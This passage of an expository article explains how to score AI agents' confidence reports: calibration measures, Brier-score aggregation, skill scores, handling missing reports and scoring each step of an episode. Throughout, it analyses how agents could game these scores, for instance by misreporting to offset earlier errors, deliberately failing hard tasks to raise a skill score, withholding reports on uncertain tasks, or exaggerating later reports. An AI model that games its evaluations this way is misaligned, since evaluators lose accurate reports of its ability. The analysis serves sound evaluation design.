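An agent that sees earlier results before making later reports can also game ECE by choosing later reports that offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks that come in threes. The first has an even chance of success, the second is certain to fail and the third is certain to succeed. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Exactly half of the tasks it rates at 0.5 will rarely succeed, so its ECE is usually slightly above 0. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5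 on the first task. If the first task succeeds, the forecaster reports 0.5 again on the task certain to fail, and if the first task fails, it reports 0.5 on the task certain to succeed. Exactly half of the tasks it rates at 0.5 then succeed, so its ECE is 0. However, its average Brier loss is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes its expected penalty, at least approximately, by reporting them. They also want the measure to be *complete*, meaning that the average penalty for correct reports shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, and *sound*, meaning that the average penalty for systematically wrong reports does not. ECE is complete and sound but far from truthful. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest agent with a 50% chance of success on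 every task receives an average penalty of 0.25 however many tasks it attempts.

Haghtalab and colleagues base their own measure on the *smooth calibration error*. This is the largest total that the errors y − r can reach when they are added up using weights that may change only gradually with the report. Reports of 0.60 and 0.61 therefore get nearly the same weight. They compute this error on a random subset of the tasks and average over all possible subsets. A forecaster can't tell which of its past errors will count, so it gains little by misreporting later to cancel them. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses the same kind of subsampling for a measure designed around the decisions people make with forecasts, and proves approximate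 truthfulness when the true probabilities vary somewhat at random.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful in this sequential setting. Their simplest illustration has n tasks with even odds of success, followed by n tasks that are certain to succeed. In rare cases, the first n tasks all fail, and a forecaster who honestly reported 0.5 for each looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain successes, half of the tasks with a 0.5 report succeed, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that gives better scores to calibrated-looking records has to reward this misreporting. The illustration assumes that the measure ignores the order of the tasks, but the full proof does not.

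The gain is tiny because the lie lowers the penalty only in rare cases. For 20 tasks with even odds, the chance that all fail is about one in a million. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the ratio of the penalty for honest reporting to the lowest achievable penalty approaches 1 very quickly as the number of tasks grows. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from an existing calibration measure, then add a small multiple of the Brier score to penalize large departures from honesty.

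The *averaged two-bin calibration error* of Hartline and colleagues is exactly truthful if the agent gives all its reports before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. For each cut-off q between 0 and 1, they split the tasks into two bins, those with reports below q and the rest. They add up r − y in each bin, square each total, and divide the sum of the two squares by the square of the number of tasks. The error is the average of the result over all values of q. For agents A and B in the example, both bins total zero at every cut-off, so the error is 0. For agent C, the totals are 5 on the easy tasks and 15 on the hard ones. A cut-off up to 0.6 puts all the tasks in one bin and gives 20² = 400, while a higher cut-off gives 15² + 5² = 250. The average over q is 340, and dividing by 100² gives 0.034.

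The proof rests on the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. For any fixed bin, the expected squared total is

(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second term, summed over all bins, is the same however the tasks are divided, so an agent gains nothing by misreporting to change the bins. The usual binned error lacks this protection because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of tasks in the bin, which makes some divisions more favorable than others. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends exact truthfulness to predictions with more than two outcomes and finds that the resulting errors rank predictors consistently when the number of bins changes.

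The independence assumption could easily fail for a coding agent, for example if one broken software library makes ten of its tasks fail together. And even an exactly truthful calibration measure rewards resolution only slightly. If an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, the expected two-bin error is 0.0015 for B, which reports honestly, and 0.0024 for A. Both errors shrink toward zero as the number of tasks grows, while the difference between A's and B's expected Brier scores stays at 0.09.

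### Ranking and recalibration

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the reports rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure.

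Agent B's 60 successes and 40 failures form 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher report in 1,575 of them, the two tie in 750, and the failure has the higher report in 75. Counting each tie as half, B's AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or about 0.81. C's is the same because it puts the tasks in the same order, and A's is 0.5 because every pair ties. How ties are counted matters for agents that favor round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the success has the strictly higher report, and taken literally it would give B 0.66 and A 0.

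An agent that reported 0.52 on the easy tasks and 0.51 on the hard ones would also have an AUROC of 0.81. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the confidences match the actual success rates. Unlike AUROC, resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower success. The agent that reverses B's reports has the same resolution as B, 0.09, because its groups have the same success rates, but its AUROC is only 0.19.

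When reports rank tasks well but have the wrong scale, a developer can fix the scale afterwards through *recalibration*, which uses the outcomes of past tasks to learn a function that converts each report into a better one. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(ar + b)), where r is the report, by choosing a and b. *Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. Given enough data, either method would learn to convert C's 1.0 to 0.9 and its 0.6 to 0.3. That turns C's reports into B's and lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15.

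Recalibration can't help agent A, because any function of a constant report is also constant, and 0.6 is already the best constant. More generally, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that a function that never decreases leaves AUROC unchanged except for the effect of ties. Isotonic regression can create ties by giving neighboring reports the same value. It would merge both values of the agent with B's reports reversed into 0.6, producing agent A. Platt scaling keeps the order of reports as long as a is positive, but for the reversed agent it would fit a negative a and recover B's reports.

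Correctable miscalibration accounted for much of the Brier score of Alves and Vermeersch's classifier. Platt scaling reduced the classifier's miscalibration from 0.07 to 0.0001 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of the eight methods they compared, while its AUROC stayed at 0.88. The Brier score of the model's stated confidence was still 0.15 after Platt scaling because stated confidence had so little resolution to begin with.

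The developer should fit the conversion on tasks that are not used for training or for the final test. The conversion may stop working when the tasks change. When Alves and Vermeersch's unscaled classifier gave an answer at least 0.5, the answer was correct 95% of the time on the original kinds of question, but 88% of the time on six other sets of questions that were harder for the model.

### Reporting the parts from a small sample

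People often object that the Brier score, as a single number, doesn't show what is wrong with an agent. For example, suppose agent D is calibrated but is worse than B at distinguishing tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. It reports 0.8 on 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed, and 0.4 on the other 50, of which 20 succeed. Its Brier score is 0.20, the same as C's, but C needs recalibration, while D needs better information about its tasks or better use of the information it has.

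An obvious solution is to report the Brier score's components along with the total. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar by reporting calibration, AUROC and the Brier score separately for each agent, although they use only the Brier score in their overall measure of predictability. Lin and colleagues conclude that a useful confidence signal needs both good calibration and resolution.

Measured resolution depends on the reference forecast, and Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy to beat. In an example with forecasts of European summer temperatures, changing the reference from the historical average pattern to a forecast based on the previous year cut the measured resolution by nearly half. Similarly, if a benchmark already labels its tasks as easy or hard, anyone could match B's score of 0.15 by reporting the past success rate for each label, so B's reports would add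 no information beyond the labels.

Small samples distort the parts as well. A group's observed success rate differs from its true rate by chance, which inflates measured miscalibration on average. In a group of n_k tasks with true rate p_k, the squared gap between the report and the observed rate is too large by p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k on average. For agent B, with two groups of 50, this adds only 0.003 to miscalibration. If B varied its reports slightly, so that the 100 tasks fell into 20 groups of five, its measured miscalibration would average about 0.03, although the true value is almost zero. Measured resolution would also rise, from 0.09 to about 0.12, because chance spreads the groups' observed rates apart. If every report is different, measured miscalibration equals the whole Brier score and measured resolution equals p̄(1 − p̄), regardless of what the agent knows. The Brier score itself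 has no such bias, because the errors in its parts cancel.

Putting similar reports into bins makes the groups larger, but the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the calculation replaces each report with its bin's average. Siegert avoids this by computing the parts as differences between scores, and suggests fitting a smooth curve such as Platt's, instead of using raw group frequencies, when there are many distinct reports. Statisticians have developed corrections for the bias. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, finds that the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample, and gives formulas for the sampling variance of the corrected and uncorrected estimates. An evaluator can use these formulas to put error bars on each part.

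## How are scores combined over many episodes?

A strictly proper rule makes an honest report best for a single episode, but evaluators usually judge an agent on its combined score over hundreds of episodes. Whether honesty is still best depends on how evaluators combine the scores.

### Averages preserve the incentive

A plain average keeps honesty best. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes depend on each other, so the expected Brier score over n episodes is

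(1/n) Σ [(rᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the true probability given what the agent knows when it makes report i. Each report appears in only one term, so the agent minimizes the total by setting every rᵢ equal to pᵢ. If one broken software library can make ten tasks fail together, the average is noisier, but honest reports still minimize its expected value. If the agent sees the first task fail before it reports on the second, its honest second report is the lower, updated probability.

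The same argument covers any weighted average whose positive weights the evaluator fixes in advance. For example, database tasks could count five times as much as formatting tasks. But weights that depend on the outcome change the incentive. If failures count double, an agent with a 70% chance of success minimizes its expected penalty, 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.6r², by reporting 54%.

The argument also assumes that a report doesn't affect later episodes or their scores. If an evaluator gave harder tasks to agents that reported high confidence, an agent could gain by understating its confidence early on to keep getting easier tasks.

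### Prizes for the top rank

Forecasters can also do better by misreporting when only first place matters. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, and her expected Brier loss rises only from 0.16 to 0.18.

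People do this in real competitions. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing a winner makes honesty strictly best. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead, in which each of the n competitors starts with a 1/n chance of winning. That chance then changes by 1/n times the difference between the competitor's reward, 1 − (r − y)², and the average reward of the others. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning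 if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

A single lottery often picks someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With many events, the organizers can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

### The Brier Index

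ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models to predict world events such as changes in inflation. In March 2026 its leaderboard switched from the Brier score to a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

The square root turns squared errors back into units of probability, and the subtraction makes higher values better. Always reporting 50% gives an index of 50%. A Brier score of 0.103, the best by any model at the time, gives about 68%. The index can differ from the percentage of correct predictions. A forecaster who reports 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of 51%.

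A lower Brier score always gives a higher index, so converting the average leaves the ranking unchanged. Kučinskas and colleagues first concluded from this that the index is also strictly proper. They withdrew the claim in an addendum of March 5, 2026, after two readers objected. For a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which rewards reports of 0 or 1.

The distortion shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose an agent has an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each task and gives the same report every time. The report that maximizes its expected index is 100% for two tasks but about 72% for ten. Because of the square root, the expected index depends on both the mean of the average loss and how much that average varies by chance, and it varies less with more tasks. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so little distortion should remain.

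However, it matters whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to the index. Converting each question's score separately and then averaging would rank models by absolute error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that averaging the indices of two question types can also change the ranking. An agent with Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.25 on the two types has a mean Brier score of 0.13 and a mean index of 70%. An agent that scores 0.12 on both has a better mean Brier score but a lower mean index, 65%.

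### Agents with different success rates

The Brier score favors agents whose outcomes are predictable, which is a problem when agents report on their own work and so produce different outcomes. Models that forecast inflation avoid this because they are all scored on the same outcomes. An agent that always fails and always reports 0% gets a perfect score of 0. An agent that guesses at random among four answers and reports 25% scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.24 of an agent that is right 60% of the time, can't tell which answers are right, and reports 60%.

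Raw scores therefore can't rank agents of different ability, even when the agents express confidence in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If a share a of its answers is correct, its Brier score is

q² + a(1 − 2q).

With q = 0.9, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.17. The paper proposes comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and finds that this often reverses which model looks better calibrated.

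But selecting questions by outcome creates its own distortion. Suppose two agents each have an independent 70% chance of answering any question correctly. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. Among just those questions, 84% of answers are correct, so honest reports of 70% look underconfident. The method can reveal where two models differ, but it would be a poor target for training.

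A *skill score* measures improvement over a reference forecast. With the agent's own base rate p̄ as the reference, it is

skill = 1 − Brier score / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the earlier example with a base rate of 60%, agent A, which always reported 0.6, has a skill of 0. Agent B, which reported the true rates of 0.9 and 0.3, has a skill of 0.375, and the overconfident agent C has 0.17. Hathidara's household agents, whose low Brier scores largely reflected a low base rate, have skills of only about 0 to 0.18. For the agent that always fails, the reference score is 0, so skill is undefined.

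An evaluator should compute the skill score from average losses, not task by task. *Kairosis* (2024) notes that skill scores are in general not strictly proper, because the reference forecast's loss depends on the outcome. If the reference forecast is 80%, a task-by-task score divides the agent's loss by 0.04 after a success and by 0.64 after a failure. The same loss then counts 16 times as much after a success, and an agent with a 70% chance of success would do best to report 97%.

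The skill score corrects for the base rate but doesn't measure ability, and an agent can raise it by failing on purpose. Suppose agent B deliberately failed all 50 hard tasks and reported 0 on them. Its skill score would rise from 0.375 to 0.82, while its success rate would fall from 60% to 45%. An evaluator who published only the skill score would rank B higher than if it had tried on every task.

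Accuracy should therefore be reported alongside any score of confidence reports. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plots the two together for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103 and 82.7% accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, but only 70.5% accuracy.

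### Adjusting for question difficulty

Agents' scores are also hard to compare when the agents face different questions. Models join ForecastBench at different times, and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe an adjustment for this, which works out as

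adjusted score = Brier loss − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Suppose one agent scores 0.20 on questions with difficulty 0.25, and another scores 0.08 on questions with difficulty 0.05. With an average difficulty of 0.15, their adjusted scores are 0.10 and 0.18, so the first agent has the better adjusted score despite its worse raw score.

For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses the squared error of the market price as the difficulty. That error depends on the outcome, but the agent's report can't change it, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best. Dividing by it would. For questions generated from datasets, a statistical model estimates difficulty by treating each loss as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's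 simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

The market adjustment works best if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it differs. When the market's loss rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's full loss favors forecasters who face harder questions. This had a negligible effect on the superforecasters' score because their questions happened to balance out.

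A change in average question difficulty can also change a published index, even if everyone's forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August as harder questions entered the pool, although their advantage over the market stayed at 0.0173.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison between models and superforecasters is extrapolated, not head-to-head. The objection is sound. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the two can be compared only through other models.

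The adjustment works poorly for agents' reports about their own work. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a task's success probability measures its difficulty for one agent. If strong agents are certain to solve a task and know it, their average loss is near 0. A weaker agent that has an even chance of solving it, and honestly reports that chance, would have an expected loss of 0.25 and appear to be a poor judge of itself. Even on identical tasks, an evaluator needs to look at success rates and skill.

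### Task types and repeated runs

Suppose an agent completes 900 formatting tasks and 100 database migrations. The average over all episodes estimates the loss on a typical task from this mix. Averaging within each type and then across the two types gives migrations half the weight, so the more numerous formatting tasks don't obscure poor reports on migrations. Both averages reward honest reports if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, but the second is noisier because half its weight is on only 100 tasks. ForecastBench gives market questions as a group the same weight as dataset questions. By August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

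The choice of weights doesn't always matter. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) compared 24 models on 750 questions about a simulated world and found that their ranking barely changed when equal weights were replaced with weights that corrected for how the researchers had selected the questions.

Repeated runs of one task provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If an agent attempts T tasks K times each, the variance of its average loss is

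(variance between tasks)/T + (variance between runs of a task)/(TK).

Suppose the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task are both 0.04. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error of the average (its typical chance error) is 0.028. Eight runs per task reduce it to 0.021, and more reruns could not bring it below 0.020. Running 800 different tasks once each would reduce it to 0.010. Reruns still help estimate p on individual tasks.

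Error bars should reflect variation both between runs and between questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their 200 questions three times and report the standard deviation across runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If losses vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, that choice alone contributes a standard error of 0.014, far more than the gap between the best model and the human volunteer. Hathidara instead uses a *task-level bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the tasks, keeping all the data from each task together, and recomputes the result.

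### How many episodes a comparison needs

When two sets of reports concern the same outcomes, an evaluator can reduce the noise by subtracting their losses on each task before averaging. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out the effect for agents that compete against a prediction market. If the market price is b, the agent's advantage on one question is

(b − y)² − (r − y)² = b² − r² − 2(b − r)y.

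Only y is random, and its variance is p(1 − p), so the variance of the advantage is

4p(1 − p)(b − r)².

An agent that copies the market has an advantage of exactly 0 every time. Reports further from the market price make the difference noisier.

To detect a true average advantage d in 80% of experiments, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, an evaluator needs about 6.18/d² times this variance in independent questions. For events with even odds and reports that differ from the market by 0.15, that is 0.139/d²:

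| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a benchmark with about 350 predictions per agent. The best simulated agent scored 0.1945 and the market 0.1995, each with a standard error of about 0.010. If the two scores were treated as independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.014. Pairing them reduced it to 0.0036. The agent's advantage of 0.005 still wasn't statistically significant, and at that noise level an evaluator would need nearly 1,200 predictions to detect it reliably.

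These numbers apply when both reports concern the same outcome, as when an evaluator compares two ways of asking for confidence in the same finished episodes. Two agents that attempt the same bug can have different outcomes, so pairing removes less noise. If the agents succeed independently, each 80% of the time, and report about 80% confidence, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 1,780 tasks. It takes fewer if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

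Close rankings are hard to establish even with many questions. On ForecastBench in July 2026, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy.

Testing many agents at once makes false positives more likely. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market price when tested individually, but no entry did after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 were significantly worse.

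### Missing and unreadable reports

Agents sometimes report no confidence, or report it in a form the evaluator's software can't read. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) averages scores only over questions with a valid forecast. An agent can improve such an average by not reporting its confidence on uncertain tasks. If agent B reported only on the 50 easy tasks, its Brier score would improve from 0.15 to 0.09.

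*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the general rule that a forecaster with an average Brier score of q(1 − q), where q is below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between q and 1 − q, even if it knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, that means skipping everything between 10% and 90%. An agent may omit reports on hard tasks unintentionally, for instance because it runs out of space to answer, and leaving those tasks out of the average also makes the agent look better than it is.

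If the episode has an outcome, a simple remedy is to treat a missing report as 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25. An honest report never has an expected loss above 0.25, so leaving it out can't help. ForecastBench fills gaps this way and also requires models to answer at least 95% of questions. The human forecasting tournaments in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) instead gave forecasters the median score of their group for the days before their first forecast. With that rule, a forecaster who expects to do worse than the median can gain by waiting.

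ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept refusals and unreadable replies in the average because dropping them would favor models that refuse hard questions. They replaced each one with a random choice among the four answers at 25% confidence, which has an expected loss of 0.1875. This leaves a smaller loophole. An honest model with a 60% chance of being right expects a loss of 0.24, so refusing would improve its Brier score, though its accuracy would suffer. The same is true for any chance between 25% and 75%. Most refusals on one question type, which asked for specific words from well-known books, came from concerns about copyright and not from uncertainty. A deliberate "I don't know" needs a scoring rule of its own, and unfinished episodes raise a separate problem because they have no outcome yet.

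When comparing two agents, an evaluator can use only the tasks on which both gave readable reports, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does with a matched set of 46 tasks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may leave out the hardest tasks. Publishing the share of missing reports lets readers judge how much they could affect the result. Every Brier loss lies between 0 and 1, so if 2% of an agent's reports are missing, including them could change its average by at most 0.02. A change of that size could reverse a difference of 0.01 between two agents, but would matter little if the difference were 0.10.

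## How can confidence be scored while an episode is still running?

An agent that reports its confidence only once, before it starts, can't tell its user that the work has since gone wrong. Some evaluators therefore ask for a new report after every step. All of these reports concern the same final outcome, so the evaluator can score them only when the episode is over. Write r_t for the report after step t and p_t for the true probability at that point:

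p_t = the probability that y = 1, given everything the agent has done and seen up to step t.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, interpret p_t as the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued many times from the restored state after step t.

### Why the probability rises and falls

Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug and is about to run a quick test, which will pass with probability 0.6. A pass would raise the agent's chance of fixing the bug to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 15%. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15%, which is still 60%. The possible next values of p_t always average to its current value in this way, so an honest agent can expect its confidence to change but not to rise on average. Averaged over many episodes, honest reports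 stay level, as long as episodes that finish early keep counting at their last value.

Real agents' confidence reports often drift during an episode. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their chance of success after every tool call on about 500 coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their reports therefore became better at separating successes from failures in the early steps, but later became worse at it than they had been at the start.

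Kaddour and colleagues collected confidence estimates 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through coding runs and found the opposite drift, with confidence falling in 71% of cases for GPT and 97% for Claude. Lower confidence can reduce overconfidence on average, but here it didn't help identify the failing runs, because average confidence in successful and failed runs differed by at most 0.05 throughout.

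An agent can also adjust its confidence sensibly based on a mistaken judgment of its progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space, all eight models generally raised their confidence after a step they judged to be progress and lowered it after an error message. But they sometimes misjudged their steps, which inflated their forecasts of the final outcome.

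### A proper score for every step

Raghu and colleagues score the whole series of reports with what they call the *Trajectory Proper Score*. It applies a strictly proper rule to each report and adds up the results with positive weights w_t that the evaluator fixes in advance. They write it as a reward. As a loss, with the Brier rule, it is

Σ w_t (r_t − y)².

With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, an agent that reports 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 and then succeeds has a loss of 0.09/2 + 0.25/3 + 0.01/6 = 0.13.

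Honest reporting minimizes expected loss at every step, for the same reason it does in an average over episodes. Given the history at step t, the expected loss from the report r_t is w_t[(r_t − p_t)² + p_t(1 − p_t)]. This is smallest only when r_t = p_t, and r_t appears in no other term of the sum.

The weights express which steps matter most to the evaluator. Raghu and colleagues mostly use a schedule that declines linearly, like the one in the example, because errors in early reports can affect later decisions. They build it separately for each run so that the weights add up to 1, which means the first step of a short run counts for more than the first step of a long one. They note that the theorem then applies only among runs of the same length.

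This matters when an episode's length depends on whether the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success, and its successful runs take two steps while its failed runs take eight. The first report has a weight of 2/3 if the agent succeeds and 2/9 if it fails, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by first reporting 75% instead of 50%. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem. However, the loss then grows with every extra step, which could reward an agent for stopping early. If the agent knows which report is its last, the evaluator can counter this by also counting that report for each remaining step up to the limit.

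To show that the choice of score matters, Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and scored its confidence reports in 201 completed runs. The agent succeeded in 44% of the runs, but nearly all of its reports were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling mapped these three values to 33%, 34% and 47%. The log loss fell from 6.35 to 0.68, while AUROC, which depends only on the order of the reports, went from 0.62 to 0.61.

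The size of that drop depends on how the evaluator caps reports of 100%, but the Brier loss also fell, from 0.54 to 0.24. An evaluator using only AUROC would have had no reason to prefer the corrected reports, although a user who stops runs when reported confidence is below 50% would treat the two sets very differently. Neither set contained much information. Always reporting the base rate would have given a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier loss of 0.25.

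### What happens when the reports become one number

Evaluators often reduce a run's confidence reports to their average, minimum or last value, and apply the Brier loss to the result. That loss is strictly proper for the single number, but the agent controls the separate reports that go into it.

Suppose an agent's true probability is 0.5 after the first step, then becomes 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances after the second. If the score uses the average of the two reports, honest reporting gives 0.65 or 0.35. Exaggerating the second report to 1 or 0 gives 0.75 or 0.25, which is closer to the true probability after the second step, so the agent's expected loss falls. If the score uses the minimum instead, the agent gains by reporting 1 at the first step, because the minimum is then its second report.

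| What the evaluator scores | Expected loss if honest | Misreport | Expected loss with the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average report | 0.1825 | Second report moved to 1 or 0 | 0.1625 |
| Lowest report | 0.205 | First report raised to 1 | 0.16 |
| Last report | 0.16 | Any first report | 0.16 |
| Both reports, equal weights | 0.205 | Second report moved to 1 or 0 | 0.225 |

Scoring only the last report doesn't reward lying, but it doesn't constrain the agent's earlier reports. An agent could report 99% at every step before the last without lowering its score.

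Good confidence reports at the end of an episode are also weak evidence that the earlier reports were good. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models that searched the web to answer hard research questions and gave a confidence score at each step. The final scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. But in runs of at least 11 steps, none of the signals tested, including token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

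Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs and changed direction an average of 8.5 times per run. Before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with the final result (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

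Early reports can be honest and still have an AUROC near 0.5. If nothing in the first ten steps indicates whether the agent will find the answer, an honest report stays near the base rate. Li and colleagues also describe the early scores as reflecting the agent's view of its current line of search. Justified confidence in a lead can differ from the chance of eventually answering the question, so the prompt should specify that the report is about the final outcome.

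A single number can still help sort finished runs. In the data of Raghu and colleagues, the average of a run's reports ranked runs better than the last report on Tau2-Bench (AUROC 0.63 against 0.54), but the last report did better on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning (0.75 against 0.72).

### Episodes cut off by a step limit

Many benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. If the agent was asked for its chance of success *within that limit*, as in the coding experiment of Barkan and colleagues, a run that reaches the limit unfinished has failed, and the evaluator can score the agent's estimate as usual. If the agent was asked for its chance of eventually succeeding, the outcome of an unfinished run is unknown.

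Suppose 100 runs look the same after the first step. Before the time limit, 50 succeed and 20 fail. The limit stops the other 30, of which 10 would have succeeded with more time, so the true chance of eventual success is 60%. The best-scoring first report is 50/70, or about 71%, if the evaluator drops the unfinished runs, and 50% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

Raghu and colleagues correct for this by replacing the missing outcome with a probability. Let s be the chance that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued from the point where the limit stopped it. Each report before that point then has the loss

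s(1 − r_t)² + (1 − s)r_t².

In the example, s averages one third over the 30 unfinished runs, so they count as 10 successes and 20 failures, and the best first report is 60% again. The correction can't score reports the agent never made, so it rewards honesty only up to the cut-off.

The correction assumes that, for a given task, the stopping point is unrelated to when the run would have finished. It also assumes that knowing a run was stopped adds no information about its outcome beyond what the history already shows. A step limit set in advance meets both assumptions. A monitor that halts runs because they seem to be failing violates the first, and a crash caused by the agent's own malformed output violates the second because the crash is a sign of trouble.

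The evaluator also needs to know s. The most direct method is to restore the stopped runs and let them continue. Because the loss is linear in s, honest reporting still minimizes the expected loss when s is replaced by a rough estimate, as long as the estimate is right on average. But the estimate cannot come from the agent's own reports. If the evaluator set s equal to r_t, the loss would become r_t(1 − r_t), and the agent could bring it to 0 by reporting 0 or 1.

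Raghu and colleagues tested the correction on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They took 100 runs that had reached a seven-step limit and continued each up to ten times. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the agent succeeded 24% of the time on average. About two thirds of these runs never succeeded, while 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations.

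Counting all of these runs as failures makes agents with low confidence score too well and agents with high confidence score too badly. For the recalibrated reports, which were mostly low, it gave a log loss of 0.47, compared with 0.57 under the correction. For the raw reports, which were mostly high, it gave 1.93, compared with 1.29.

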